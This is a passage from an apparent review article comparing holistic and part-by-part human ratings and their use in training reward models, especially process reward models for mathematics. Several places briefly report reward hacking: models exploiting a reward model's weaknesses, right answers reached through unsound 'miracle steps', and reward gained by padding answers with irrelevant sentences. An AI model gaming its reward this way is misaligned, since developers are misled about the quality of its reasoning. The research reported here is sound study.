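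Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small, which leaves r<sub>a</sub> ≈ G R<sub>e</sub> R<sub>s</sub>. If R<sub>e</sub> is 0.6, G is 0.9 and R<sub>s</sub> is 0.75, the judge's ratings correlate 0.41 with the outcome. Replacing the judge with the formula fitted to the judge's ratings raises R<sub>s</sub> to 1 and the correlation to 0.54. In this example, inconsistency lowers the correlation more than poor weights do.

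Dawes found one published exception to the rule that a formula fitted to judges beats the judges. Loan officers classified 60 firms by whether they would go bankrupt within three years, and got 74% right on average. The formulas fitted to the officers got 72% right. But some of the financial ratios in the formulas had very skewed distributions. When Lewis Goldberg rescaled those ratios and repeated the analysis, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they came from. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly.

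A judge can have a low R<sub>s</sub> and still be consistent. A doctor who rejects every answer with a dangerous dose, however good the rest of it is, follows a strict rule that a linear formula can't represent. The doctor's R<sub>s</sub> would be low, but C would be high because the departures from the linear formula are correct. Most of the evidence that C is close to zero comes from predicting outcomes like grades and job performance, where one bad score rarely outweighs all the good ones. That evidence is less relevant to proofs and medical advice.

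### Direct contests between part ratings and overall ratings

In much of this research, the formula combined test scores and grades that nobody had to judge. A closer test is to have people rate either the parts of something or the whole. The US National Institutes of Health declined to have grant reviewers rate separate criteria because nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material. Hal Arkes and others later made that comparison.

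Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, asked people at scientific conventions to give each talk either one overall rating or a rating on each of five criteria. Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, significantly so in three, and significantly more across all sessions combined. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

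Ratings based on the criteria also varied less in 35 of 43 sessions. This is weaker evidence, since averaging several ratings can shrink real differences along with the noise, as in Cho's experiment with jobs. Five ratings probably also take longer than one, and extra overall ratings might have produced part of the same gain in agreement. The experiments had no independent measure of which talks were best.

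In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) studied choices between pairs, the usual training data for reward models. In the first two of their three experiments, people rated colleges overall, rated them separately on four characteristics, and chose between pairs of them. The combined ratings of the characteristics matched people's choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

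The combined ratings also followed the four characteristics more closely. This was partly inevitable, because people who rate each characteristic and have a formula add up the results can hardly bring in anything else. The third experiment, on job applicants, tested whether people like overall ratings because they leave room for appealing but illegitimate criteria. Separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between relevant and irrelevant characteristics, but participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

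Research on job analysis, in which workers describe what their own jobs require, has more mixed results. In *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (1980), Cornelius and Lyness had 115 workers rate their jobs on 13 scales, twice, several weeks apart. Some rated the job as a whole, while others rated each task and an algorithm combined the ratings. The algorithm's scores agreed more between workers, but they were no more stable over time (a correlation of 0.82 between sessions, against 0.80). They were also no closer to the ratings of supervisors and professional job analysts, so the higher agreement came with no sign of higher validity.

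Two other comparisons of job ratings also give little support to part ratings. In *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales*, some workers did an additional mental task while rating. Overall ratings were more stable across conditions (0.74) than ratings of parts (0.66), although workers agreed least when they gave overall ratings while doing the extra task. *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity* compared overall ratings of activities in O*NET, a US database of occupations, with scores calculated by formula from more detailed questions. The two matched poorly, so at least one was a poor measure of the activities.

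Only one of these direct comparisons measured accuracy and found a gain. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* (1990), people rated videotaped lectures at three levels of detail. Splitting the judgment into more parts improved accuracy and agreement between raters. Asking raters to estimate how often the lecturer did something well or badly, instead of using an ordinary rating scale, improved neither.

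### Where overall ratings hold up

Medical schools have long debated the same choice. In a clinical skills examination, students or junior doctors move between stations and perform a task at each. Examiners can tick off actions on a checklist or give global ratings, which are broad judgments of how well the candidate performed.

In 1996, 53 surgical residents took an eight-station examination, operating on models. Two qualified surgeons marked each station. One completed a task checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating. The global ratings were at least as reliable as the checklists, and later research on simulated medical tasks has also found them to be as reliable or more so. In an emergency care course, raters who watched videos of 22 residents agreed poorly on checklist scores for correctness (0.30) and timeliness (0.39), and somewhat better on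 a broader scale of clinical competence (0.49).

Other examinations found no difference. In *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments for performance rating*, which used simulated pediatric emergencies, agreement between raters exceeded 0.9 for both the checklist and the global scale. The global scale described each level of performance, and the paper stresses the importance of scale design and rater training.

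A checklist can miss part of what makes a surgeon good. Someone who performs every listed action slowly and clumsily can get full marks, even though an expert would notice the clumsiness at once. But a confident manner could impress different examiners at all eight stations, which would raise the reliability of their overall ratings without measuring surgical skill.

Some parts are also harder to judge than the whole. *A Prototype Public Speaking Skills Assessment* (Joe, Kitchen and colleagues, 2015) compared expert and non-expert raters of speeches by 17 people. Inter-rater reliability was 0.63 for the overall score, 0.65 for visual aids, 0.41 for persuasion and 0.23 for word choice. A sum of these ratings could still be more reliable than the overall score, because errors on different parts may cancel. But a developer who trains a reward model on each part separately would have very noisy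 labels for word choice.

In analytic marking of written work, the teacher scores each criterion and a rule combines the scores, while in holistic marking the teacher considers all the criteria together. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) summarises reviews that found neither method clearly better. Some studies found that teachers agree with one another more when they mark analytically, and others found the opposite. Supporters of holistic marking argue that a weighted sum can't represent thresholds, such as a rule that an essay without an argument should fail however well written it is. The paper accepts that they may be right but finds little evidence that teachers' overall marks capture such rules correctly.

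The same paper examined 3,436 marks for exam essays at a British university. Teachers recorded a level for each criterion but chose the final mark holistically. A statistical model estimated how much each criterion contributed to the marks, and its ranking of the most important criteria differed from what the teachers expected. Ratings of each criterion can therefore be useful even when a person sets the final score, because they can be used to check what that person is rewarding.

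### Giving each part to a different rater

When one person rates all the parts, a single impression can affect every rating. A developer could avoid this by having a different person rate each part. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of dividing up the rating of job and university applications. Each evaluator either rates every attribute of a few applicants separately or rates one attribute of many applicants. In both schemes, a formula combines the ratings.

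People may get better at judging something as they see more examples of it. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed 200 online workers some applicants' scores and asked which fifth of all applicants each score belonged to. Workers who saw 5 scores were off by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 were off by 0.84. In the group that saw 20, the average error fell from 0.95 on the first five scores to 0.74 on the last five. The workers were only placing numbers in a range, though, which is a different skill from judging a paragraph.

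The effect on prejudice is less predictable. Wang and colleagues considered two evaluators and two equally informative attributes, with half of the applicants from a disadvantaged group. Suppose one evaluator is fair and the other gives everyone in that group a zero. If each evaluator rates both attributes of half the applicants, the best applicant is wrongly rejected a quarter of the time, because that person has a 50% chance of being disadvantaged and a 50% chance of being assigned to the unfair evaluator. If each evaluator rates one attribute of everyone, all disadvantaged applicants lose half their score, so the best of them is chosen only if they are more than twice as good as the best of the others. Splitting the attributes is better only if this happens more than 25% of the time. But if the prejudice affects just one attribute, splitting them is never worse.

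Giving each step of an AI system's output to a different rater removes the part of the error correlation that comes from one rater's impression. In the earlier example of ten steps with an error correlation of 0.2, using ten raters would reduce the noise variance of the sum from 28 to 10. Errors that all ten raters share, such as trusting a confident tone, would remain.

The amount of reading needed to split steps between raters depends on how much context each rater needs. If ten people each rate one step of a solution and read everything before it, they read 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps between them. Five people could each rate all ten steps by reading 50 in total. If their errors are independent, averaging their totals gives a noise variance of 28/5 = 5.6, compared with 10 when the steps are split. Splitting is therefore more attractive for steps that people can judge without reading the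 others, such as a factual claim with a source attached, than for a long chain of reasoning.

A single rater can also save effort by stopping early. Wang and colleagues simulated evaluators who looked at an applicant's second attribute only if the first was good enough. When the attributes correlated strongly, this saved much of the work and rarely missed the best applicant. Similarly, someone who finds a fatal error early in a proof may not need to read the rest, but ten people working in parallel can't save effort this way.

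### Rating the parts first and judging the whole later

Formulas sometimes make mistakes that any expert would notice. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for psychiatric diagnosis because it made obvious errors, even though he knew of no clinician who was more accurate overall. Letting the fever answer win despite its tenfold overdose is an error of this kind.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise for important business decisions, called the mediating assessments protocol. The decision makers first choose a few qualities to assess. People then rate each quality independently, using evidence specific to it, and nobody gives an overall opinion until all the ratings are ready. Finally, the decision makers look at all the ratings and decide using their judgment, not a formula. The delay is meant to stop an early impression from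 affecting the individual ratings, while the final judgment still allows one terrible rating to outweigh several good ones.

The evidence is mixed on having raters judge the whole after they rate the parts. Cornelius and Lyness had a third group of workers rate every task in their job and then the whole job. This was the least effective method on every measure, and its ratings correlated at only 0.60 between sessions. But the workers had to rate each task on 13 scales, which is far more tiring than assessing a handful of qualities. By contrast, in translation research by Kocmi and colleagues, the overall scores raters gave after marking errors performed at least as well as scores calculated from the marks by formula.

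Meijer and colleagues also describe adding the overall rating to the formula as one more part. They report that this doesn't usually improve decisions, and harms them only if the overall rating gets a large weight. It could still matter when the other parts miss something serious. In the fever example, answer A has a sum of 5 and answer B has a sum of 3. If a doctor also rates them 1 and 6 out of 7 overall, the totals become 6 and 9, and B ranks first. Meijer and colleagues expect lower accuracy if people can change the formula's result whenever they like.

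### Which conditions hold for reward models

Most of the studies compare a formula with experts' own judgments, but a reward model trained on holistic judgments is already a formula fitted to judges. It applies what it has learned the same way every time, which removes much of the inconsistency that makes experts less accurate than formulas. In Dawes's Illinois data, a formula fitted to each judge raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.50, and a reward model could bring a similar benefit. Equal weights raised it further, to 0.60, because the judges' usual weights were poor, and a reward model would copy those weights. Part ratings can therefore help most where people consistently overvalue something, such as style. If raters are merely inconsistent, a developer can also collect more holistic judgments.

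The parts combined in these studies also differ from the steps of an output. Every applicant has a test score and grades, so a formula can give each measure a fixed weight, but the fourth sentence of one answer has no counterpart in another. The five criteria that Arkes and colleagues used for talks apply to every talk as a whole, so they are more like ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity than ratings of single sentences. These results support scoring whole outputs on several criteria more directly than they support adding up step ratings.

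Dawes's sums worked because a higher score on each factor predicted a better result regardless of the other factors. That condition can also fail when steps depend on one another. A valid deduction that is worth a lot after a correct premise may be worth nothing after a false one. A sum can tolerate the mild interactions in the ellipse experiment, but the interaction is much stronger when a single false step invalidates a whole proof.

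Many outputs also have no later event, like a patient's survival or a student's grades, that could show which weights are right. Dawes argued that equal weights are useful in this situation, and described how the city of Denver chose a new police bullet in the 1970s. Policymakers wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and protect bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on each criterion, and the researchers weighted the three equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The chosen bullet was better than the existing one on all three, so any positive weights would have favoured it over the existing one.

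A developer could divide the work in the same way, letting patients and health authorities decide which qualities of medical advice matter and having doctors rate them. But when one answer is more complete and another is safer, the weights determine which scores higher, and the ratings alone can't show whether those weights are right. Raters may not learn the right weights from experience either. Meijer and colleagues note that people develop reliable intuition only where good clues exist and they can learn from feedback, and someone who rates medical answers seldom finds out what happened to the patient. Raters can get more feedback in mathematics, because they or a program can compare the final answer with a known solution.

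## Human step labels in mathematical reasoning

Developers have collected far more human step ratings for mathematics than for most subjects, partly because solutions divide naturally into steps and a program can check the final answer. Two studies, published in 2022 and 2023, compared reward models trained on human step labels with those trained on automatic answer checks. Neither included holistic human judgments, but both show how people label steps and how the labels help in training a reward model.

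### Marking the first major mistake

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Raters saw a problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if any. A mistake was major if the step stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right answer without undoing it. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The last step's label therefore also applies to the whole solution, so no rule is needed for combining the step labels.

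The team tested 91 candidates on four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed. The 21 candidates who gave at least three correct labels passed. The team then assigned a fifth of the training problems to two raters each, and dropped four raters whose agreement with others was below 75%. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 labelled steps.

After this cleaning, Uesato and colleagues found that raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly too high because the team had used the same doubly rated problems to decide which raters to drop. The task was also fairly easy, because the team collected labels only for problems on which the language model's most common answer was wrong, and a solution with a wrong answer often contains an obvious mistake.

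### Similar answers, different reasoning

The outcome reward model was trained on an automatic check of each solution's final answer. The process reward model was trained on the human labels, but it started as a copy of the outcome model because there were so few human labels. Each reward model then helped choose among 96 solutions per problem. With the process model, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 14.8% with the outcome model. That is a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems, which chance could easily explain.

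Uesato and colleagues also measured the reasoning error rate, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one incorrect step. It was 3.5% with the process model and 4.4% with the outcome model. The training of the language model that wrote the solutions made a much larger difference. One version imitated solutions written by people, while another was rewarded only for right final answers. When the team selected the most common answer instead of using a reward model, the two versions had similar final-answer error rates (22.3% and 23.5%, respectively), but their reasoning error rates were 11.4% and 19.8%. One solution from the second version reached the right number of face masks by using the false statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

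The better version learned from worked solutions, not from ratings of its own steps, although this result is often cited in favour of judging steps. Human ratings had a small effect by comparison. One reason may be that the outcome model had already learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the answer-check labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other fields, where bad reasoning can more easily lead to a highly rated result.

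### Two raters, one solution

To measure reasoning errors, two raters checked each of about 200 right-answer solutions from each system. The table shows how much the error rate depends on whether both raters must flag a solution or one is enough. The last column is the kappa these figures imply if the raters flag solutions equally often.

| How the system was trained | How it picks a solution | Average of raters | Both raters | At least one | Implied kappa |
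|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% | 0.25 |
| Imitates human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | 0.35 |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome model | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% | 0.05 |
| Imitates human solutions | Outcome model | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.09 |
| Imitates human solutions | Process model | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.11 |

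In the third row, the raters disagreed on 22.8 − 2.1 = 20.7% of solutions and agreed on the other 79.3%. Two people who each flagged a random 12.4% would agree on about 78.3%, so kappa is about (0.793 − 0.783)/(1 − 0.783) = 0.05. About four solutions out of 200 were flagged by both raters, and chance alone would have produced about three. Kappa could be higher if one rater was much stricter than the other, but with these figures it can be no higher than 0.14.

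These raters were competent, since the same pool had found first mistakes in the training solutions very consistently. All the solutions in the table had right answers, so errors were rare and subtle. Across all the systems, Uesato and colleagues report 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.34 on whether a solution's reasoning was correct. Some flags were also mistakes. One rater marked a solution wrong because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

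With this much noise, 3.5% and 4.4% are indistinguishable. The gap between the first two rows is more believable, because the system that imitated human solutions had the lower rate by all three measures. For a developer who can already check final answers, human step labels add the most on solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which are also the solutions these raters agreed on least.

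### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, mostly from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Raters marked a step as positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and neutral if it was unclear, for example because it was valid but misleading. To make good use of raters' time, the team looked for solutions that had wrong final answers but that its current reward model scored highly.

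Raters stopped at the first negative step, which simplified the comparison with outcome labels. Both kinds of label show whether a solution is entirely correct or contains a mistake, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

To join the project, raters had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. From this threshold, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) infers that up to a quarter of the final labels may be wrong. The screening test doesn't establish that, because 75% was the minimum score for passing, not the average. Some disagreements were also probably about neutral steps, where neither label is clearly wrong. But even small error rates matter in long solutions. If raters mislabelled a random 5% of steps, only about 60% of ten-step solutions would have entirely correct labels.

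Such errors can damage a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the effect of deliberately flipping some of the step labels in PRM800K. A process reward model that scores each step directly was highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict was more robust.

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by using each to choose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process model's choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for a majority vote. According to OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the process model's lead grew as the number of candidates increased. More candidates create more chances for a wrong solution to receive a high score, so the growing lead suggests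 that the process model made this mistake less often.

The process model also led on newer exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, which the models were unlikely to have seen during training. It scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority vote. The test had just over 200 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 3 points. The process model is probably better than the outcome model, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

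OpenAI also argued that rewarding each step improves safety because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the reward models only selected solutions and did not train the model that wrote them.

### What the comparison leaves open

The 72.4% result comes from a reward model trained on automatic answer checks. Holistic labels from mathematicians could have produced a better reward model, because mathematicians would reject some right answers reached by bad reasoning. They could also have produced a worse one, because mathematicians might miss errors in long solutions.

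The two training sets also differed in size and in how the team chose the solutions. Lightman and colleagues removed these differences in a smaller experiment, which used their large process model in place of human raters. The model labelled each step of a solution, and the solution counted as correct only if every step passed. Small reward models trained on the step labels did better than those trained on the whole-solution labels, even though the same large model produced both kinds of label. Models trained on final-answer checks did worst.

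This is good evidence that knowing where a mistake is helps a reward model learn. But the whole-solution verdicts were calculated from the step verdicts, so they contained the same labeling errors. A person judging a whole solution can make different errors. The experiment therefore holds the accuracy of the judgments fixed, but a comparison between step ratings and holistic judgments has to let it vary.

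Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, so their results also provide no evidence about sums. Using the lowest step score instead gave nearly the same results.

The raters could see the correct final answer. Someone who knows that a solution ends wrongly will keep looking until they find a mistake, and someone who knows that it ends correctly may check less carefully. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that even people with doctoral-level mathematical training needed such help. Experts who weren't sure how to solve a problem hesitated, which made them slower and less accurate, so the team gave them reference solutions. Step labels in mathematics therefore often depend on knowing the correct answer. Raters of medical advice or essays have no answer key, so they may miss more mistakes.

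### After the first mistake

After a mistake in a solution, the correctness of later steps is ambiguous, because each one may follow from the step before it and still be false. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that wrongly calculates that x = 2 when x is really 3, and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. Uesato's team counted all such later steps as incorrect, while Lightman's raters stopped before reaching them. ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find mistakes, requires models to identify only the first one.

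The convention for rating steps after a mistake can greatly change the sum. Take a ten-step solution with a mistake in step 3 and valid algebra afterwards, and give each step +1 or −1. If all the later steps count as incorrect, the total is 2 − 8 = −6. If rating stops at the mistake, it is 2 − 1 = 1. If each later step is judged by whether it follows from the one before, it is 9 − 1 = 8, which is higher than the 5 that a flawless five-step solution would get. Developers who want to add up step ratings have to choose a convention before anyone starts rating.

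Even experts find it hard to locate the first mistake in a solution. Three experts examined each solution in ProcessBench, and the team added a fourth and fifth if the first three disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five experts agreed. The table covers the remaining 3,400, which came from twelve language models. The middle columns show how often the first three experts all agreed, and the last column shows how often a solution with the right final answer contained a mistake.

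| Problems | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on correct solutions | Right answers with a flawed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures would be lower if they included the discarded solutions. Agreement is also harder to reach on flawed solutions, because the experts had to choose the same step. Some of their disagreement may therefore be about where the error is rather than whether there is one. A label for the whole solution would not show that disagreement, but it would affect a process reward model trained on one expert's labels.

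### Right answers from unsound steps

The last column of the table helps explain why Uesato's team found so little difference between the two kinds of reward model. In grade-school problems, bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer, so checking the answer is a good substitute for checking the steps. In the olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning, and an answer check would have approved them anyway.

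In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four people examined solutions that reached the right answer, from a small model that had been rewarded only for final answers, and sorted the unsound reasoning into six types. The most common was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another was generalising from a few cases. In a "miracle step", the solution makes no progress for several lines and then suddenly states the correct result.

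The model may have memorized these results from its training data. Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. This difference is consistent with memorization but doesn't rule out informed guessing.

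Stronger models made such errors too. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are much higher than they would be on a typical set because of how the problems were chosen. These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

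Mang and colleagues responded with a reward model that reads the whole solution and scores it against a rubric written for that problem. Training with this reward instead of answer checks reduced miracle steps by 71%. On a 2024 US competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The comparison supports checking the reasoning, but it doesn't favour rating each step separately, because this reward judges the entire solution. They argue that ordinary process reward models are often too generic to catch subtle faults such as miracle steps.

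### Replacing the raters with continuations

Because expert raters are expensive, developers soon turned to automatic step labels, usually based on continuations. In the simplest version, a step counts as correct if at least one of several continuations from it reaches the right answer. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a way to find the first mistake with fewer continuations. The program tests the middle of the solution, moves to the half that must contain the mistake, and repeats. For a 16-step solution with eight continuations per test, this takes about 32 continuations instead of 128.

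Automatic labels based on a model's continuations can pass a wrong step if the model repairs it, or fail a correct step if the model is too weak to finish the solution. In January 2026, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compared such labels with the human ones in PRM800K. Across seven models, only 61–67% of the automatic labels matched. Having another model reject continuations that had repaired the step raised this to at most 71%.

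A reward model can learn these errors. In one example from the same paper, a reward model trained on automatic labels gave 89 out of 100 to a step that treats 481, which is 13 × 37, as prime. In another, it gave 40 to a correct conversion from base 3.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. It tested how well each version found the first mistake in flawed ProcessBench solutions and how often it picked a right answer from eight candidates. The ProcessBench score, called F1, is high only if a model both locates those mistakes and approves correct solutions.

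| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Finding mistakes (F1) | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Continuations (an older public dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, even though they were the smallest dataset. Their advantage was largest on hard problems, but on grade-school problems the larger set of labels from continuations did better. Human labels had no advantage in picking right answers, and none of the four reward models matched a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%.

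One explanation from Zhang and colleagues is that a test that counts right answers gives full credit to a flawed solution that happens to end correctly, so a reward model loses points for rejecting it. Labels from continuations predict whether the final answer will be right, which is what this test measures. Another possible reason is that the solutions in PRM800K came from a different model, while the continuation and judge labels were for solutions from models closely related to the one used in the test. The differences in the last column are also small. Which labels look best depends on whether a developer wants right answers or sound reasoning.

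Better processing has since closed much of the gap. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) scored each step by dividing the share of continuations from it that succeeded by the model's overall success rate on the problem, capping the result at 1. If a model solves a problem only 40% of the time, a step from which 40% of continuations succeed therefore loses no credit. They also softened the labels of steps just before a suspected mistake, because the automatic method often places mistakes too late. Their reward model, trained on 197,000 automatically labelled samples, outperformed one trained on PRM800K at both finding mistakes and picking answers.

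### What people still label in 2026

Newer methods can train a process reward model without any labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, used the solutions in PRM800K but discarded the human labels. A language model looked at several solutions together and estimated how plausible each possible position of the first mistake was, and the reward model learned from these estimates. It picked answers about as well as reward models trained on human labels. Models trained with it exploited its weaknesses less often than models trained with a human-labeled reward model exploited that model's weaknesses. The team still used the human labels in ProcessBench to measure how well it found mistakes.

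*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) concludes that step labels are still particularly important for locating mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues trained the paper's strongest comparison model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, on labels for which the results of continuations matched a model judge's assessment. The finding therefore supports using step labels, though not necessarily human ones.

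In new subjects, people now tend to check a sample of the labels. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) used language models to label the steps of data analyses, and experts checked 100 of these labels. Of these, 86 were correct, with a weighted kappa of 0.83, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With only 100 checks, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 78% and 92%. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* instead uses planning problems, where the rules of the problem determine whether each step is valid.

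People still provide the reference judgments for difficult proofs, usually judging the proof as a whole while keeping a record of its parts. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators decide whether a complete proof is correct and note every relevant problem up to the first fatal error. They can see a language model's guess at where that error is, but are told not to trust it by default. Showing them the guess saves time, but it could also lead several annotators to the same wrong step, and their agreement would then overstate their accuracy.

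In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (October 2026), two experts graded 48 proofs from 0 to 7, with a reference solution and an official marking scheme that assigns points to parts of the argument. Each expert graded every proof alone and justified the grade in writing, and the two then resolved their disagreements together. The marking scheme adds up points, as a sum of step ratings does, but it awards them for what a proof of that problem must establish. A proof gains no points by spreading a required part over more lines, and it loses points if a required part is missing.

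## Human feedback on parts of open-ended outputs

People who rate open-ended answers have no answer key, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as a fault. Few experiments have had the same people both mark faults and choose between whole answers. Wu and colleagues ran the early experiment that came closest to this design, using questions that take about a paragraph to answer.

### Marking faults or choosing between answers

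A language model answered each question from a set of Wikipedia passages. Fifteen workers, selected with a qualification task, marked three kinds of fault in the answers. The team turned these marks into labels for clauses (irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent), sentences (wrong or unverifiable) and whole answers (incomplete). The same group also chose between whole answers in a separate task, which took about as long per question. In both tasks, the workers could see the passages and a human-written answer.

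The team then trained a reward model for each kind of fault. The first two give +1 to each clause or sentence they predict to be sound and −1 to each of the others, and the third scores completeness once, at the end. While training the language model, the team gave each token the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

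Here R<sub>k</sub>(x, y, j) is the k-th reward model's score for segment j, which ends at token T<sub>j</sub><sup>k</sup>, and the indicator 𝟙 makes the score count only at that token. The last term penalizes drifting away from the original language model, where a<sub>t</sub> is the token and s<sub>t</sub> is the text before it. The weights w<sub>k</sub> were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

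If every sentence in the fever example is one relevant clause, then without completeness and the drift penalty, answer A would score 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × (6 − 1) = 4.6, and answer B would score 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.4. Answer A, the dangerous one, still scores higher because the formula treats all factual errors as equally serious.

The weights strongly affect what the language model learns. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 shortened its answers from about 110 tokens to 75, and the share of sentences that the fact model rated as correct fell from 86% to 76%. Wu and colleagues chose weights that let all three rewards rise during training, but this criterion doesn't measure how much each fault matters to readers. With the weights they chose, a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points, so the language model can increase its reward by adding irrelevant sentences.

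On 200 test questions, workers preferred the model trained on part ratings 61 times (30.5%) and the model trained on choices 49 times (24.5%), and called the rest ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 29% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that part ratings produce better answers overall. But the test was harder for the model trained on part ratings, because the other model had trained on exactly this kind of choice.

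The evidence on completeness is stronger. Workers found the part-trained model's answer more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. They also marked fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text in its answers. However, the workers used the same definitions as the training labels, so these tests favoured the model trained on those labels.

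### What the agreement and accuracy figures measure

Two workers separately marked 300 of the answers. Wu and colleagues report how often the two workers agreed but don't correct for chance agreement. The table gives a rough correction based on their label counts, along with each reward model's accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, or of guessing at random between two answers.

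| Judgment | Raters agreed | Approximate kappa | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | 83% | 0.66 | 69.6% | 52% |
| Sentence is wrong or unverifiable | 92% | 0.82 | 77.8% | 68% |
| Answer is incomplete | 85% | 0.60 | 70.9% | 50% |
| One answer is better overall | Not given | Not given | 57.2% | 50% |

The kappa for facts may be too high because the label counts leave out sentences that workers marked only as irrelevant. Including them would make factual errors rarer and chance agreement higher. Completeness has the lowest kappa of the three and is the only one that workers judged for the answer as a whole.

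Wu and colleagues say that workers agreed more when marking each kind of fault than when choosing between answers, but their annotation appendix gives no agreement figure for the choices. Such gaps are common. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found that most major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback report no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

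Agreement on choices is low in some other projects. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), people chose between two grammatical corrections of a text or called the choice difficult. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 49.7% of the time when three AI judges had been unanimous, and 41.7% when they had split. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who repeated 75 choices between chatbot responses preferred the same response 68% of the time. These figures make Wu and colleagues' claim plausible, but they come from different tasks and raters.

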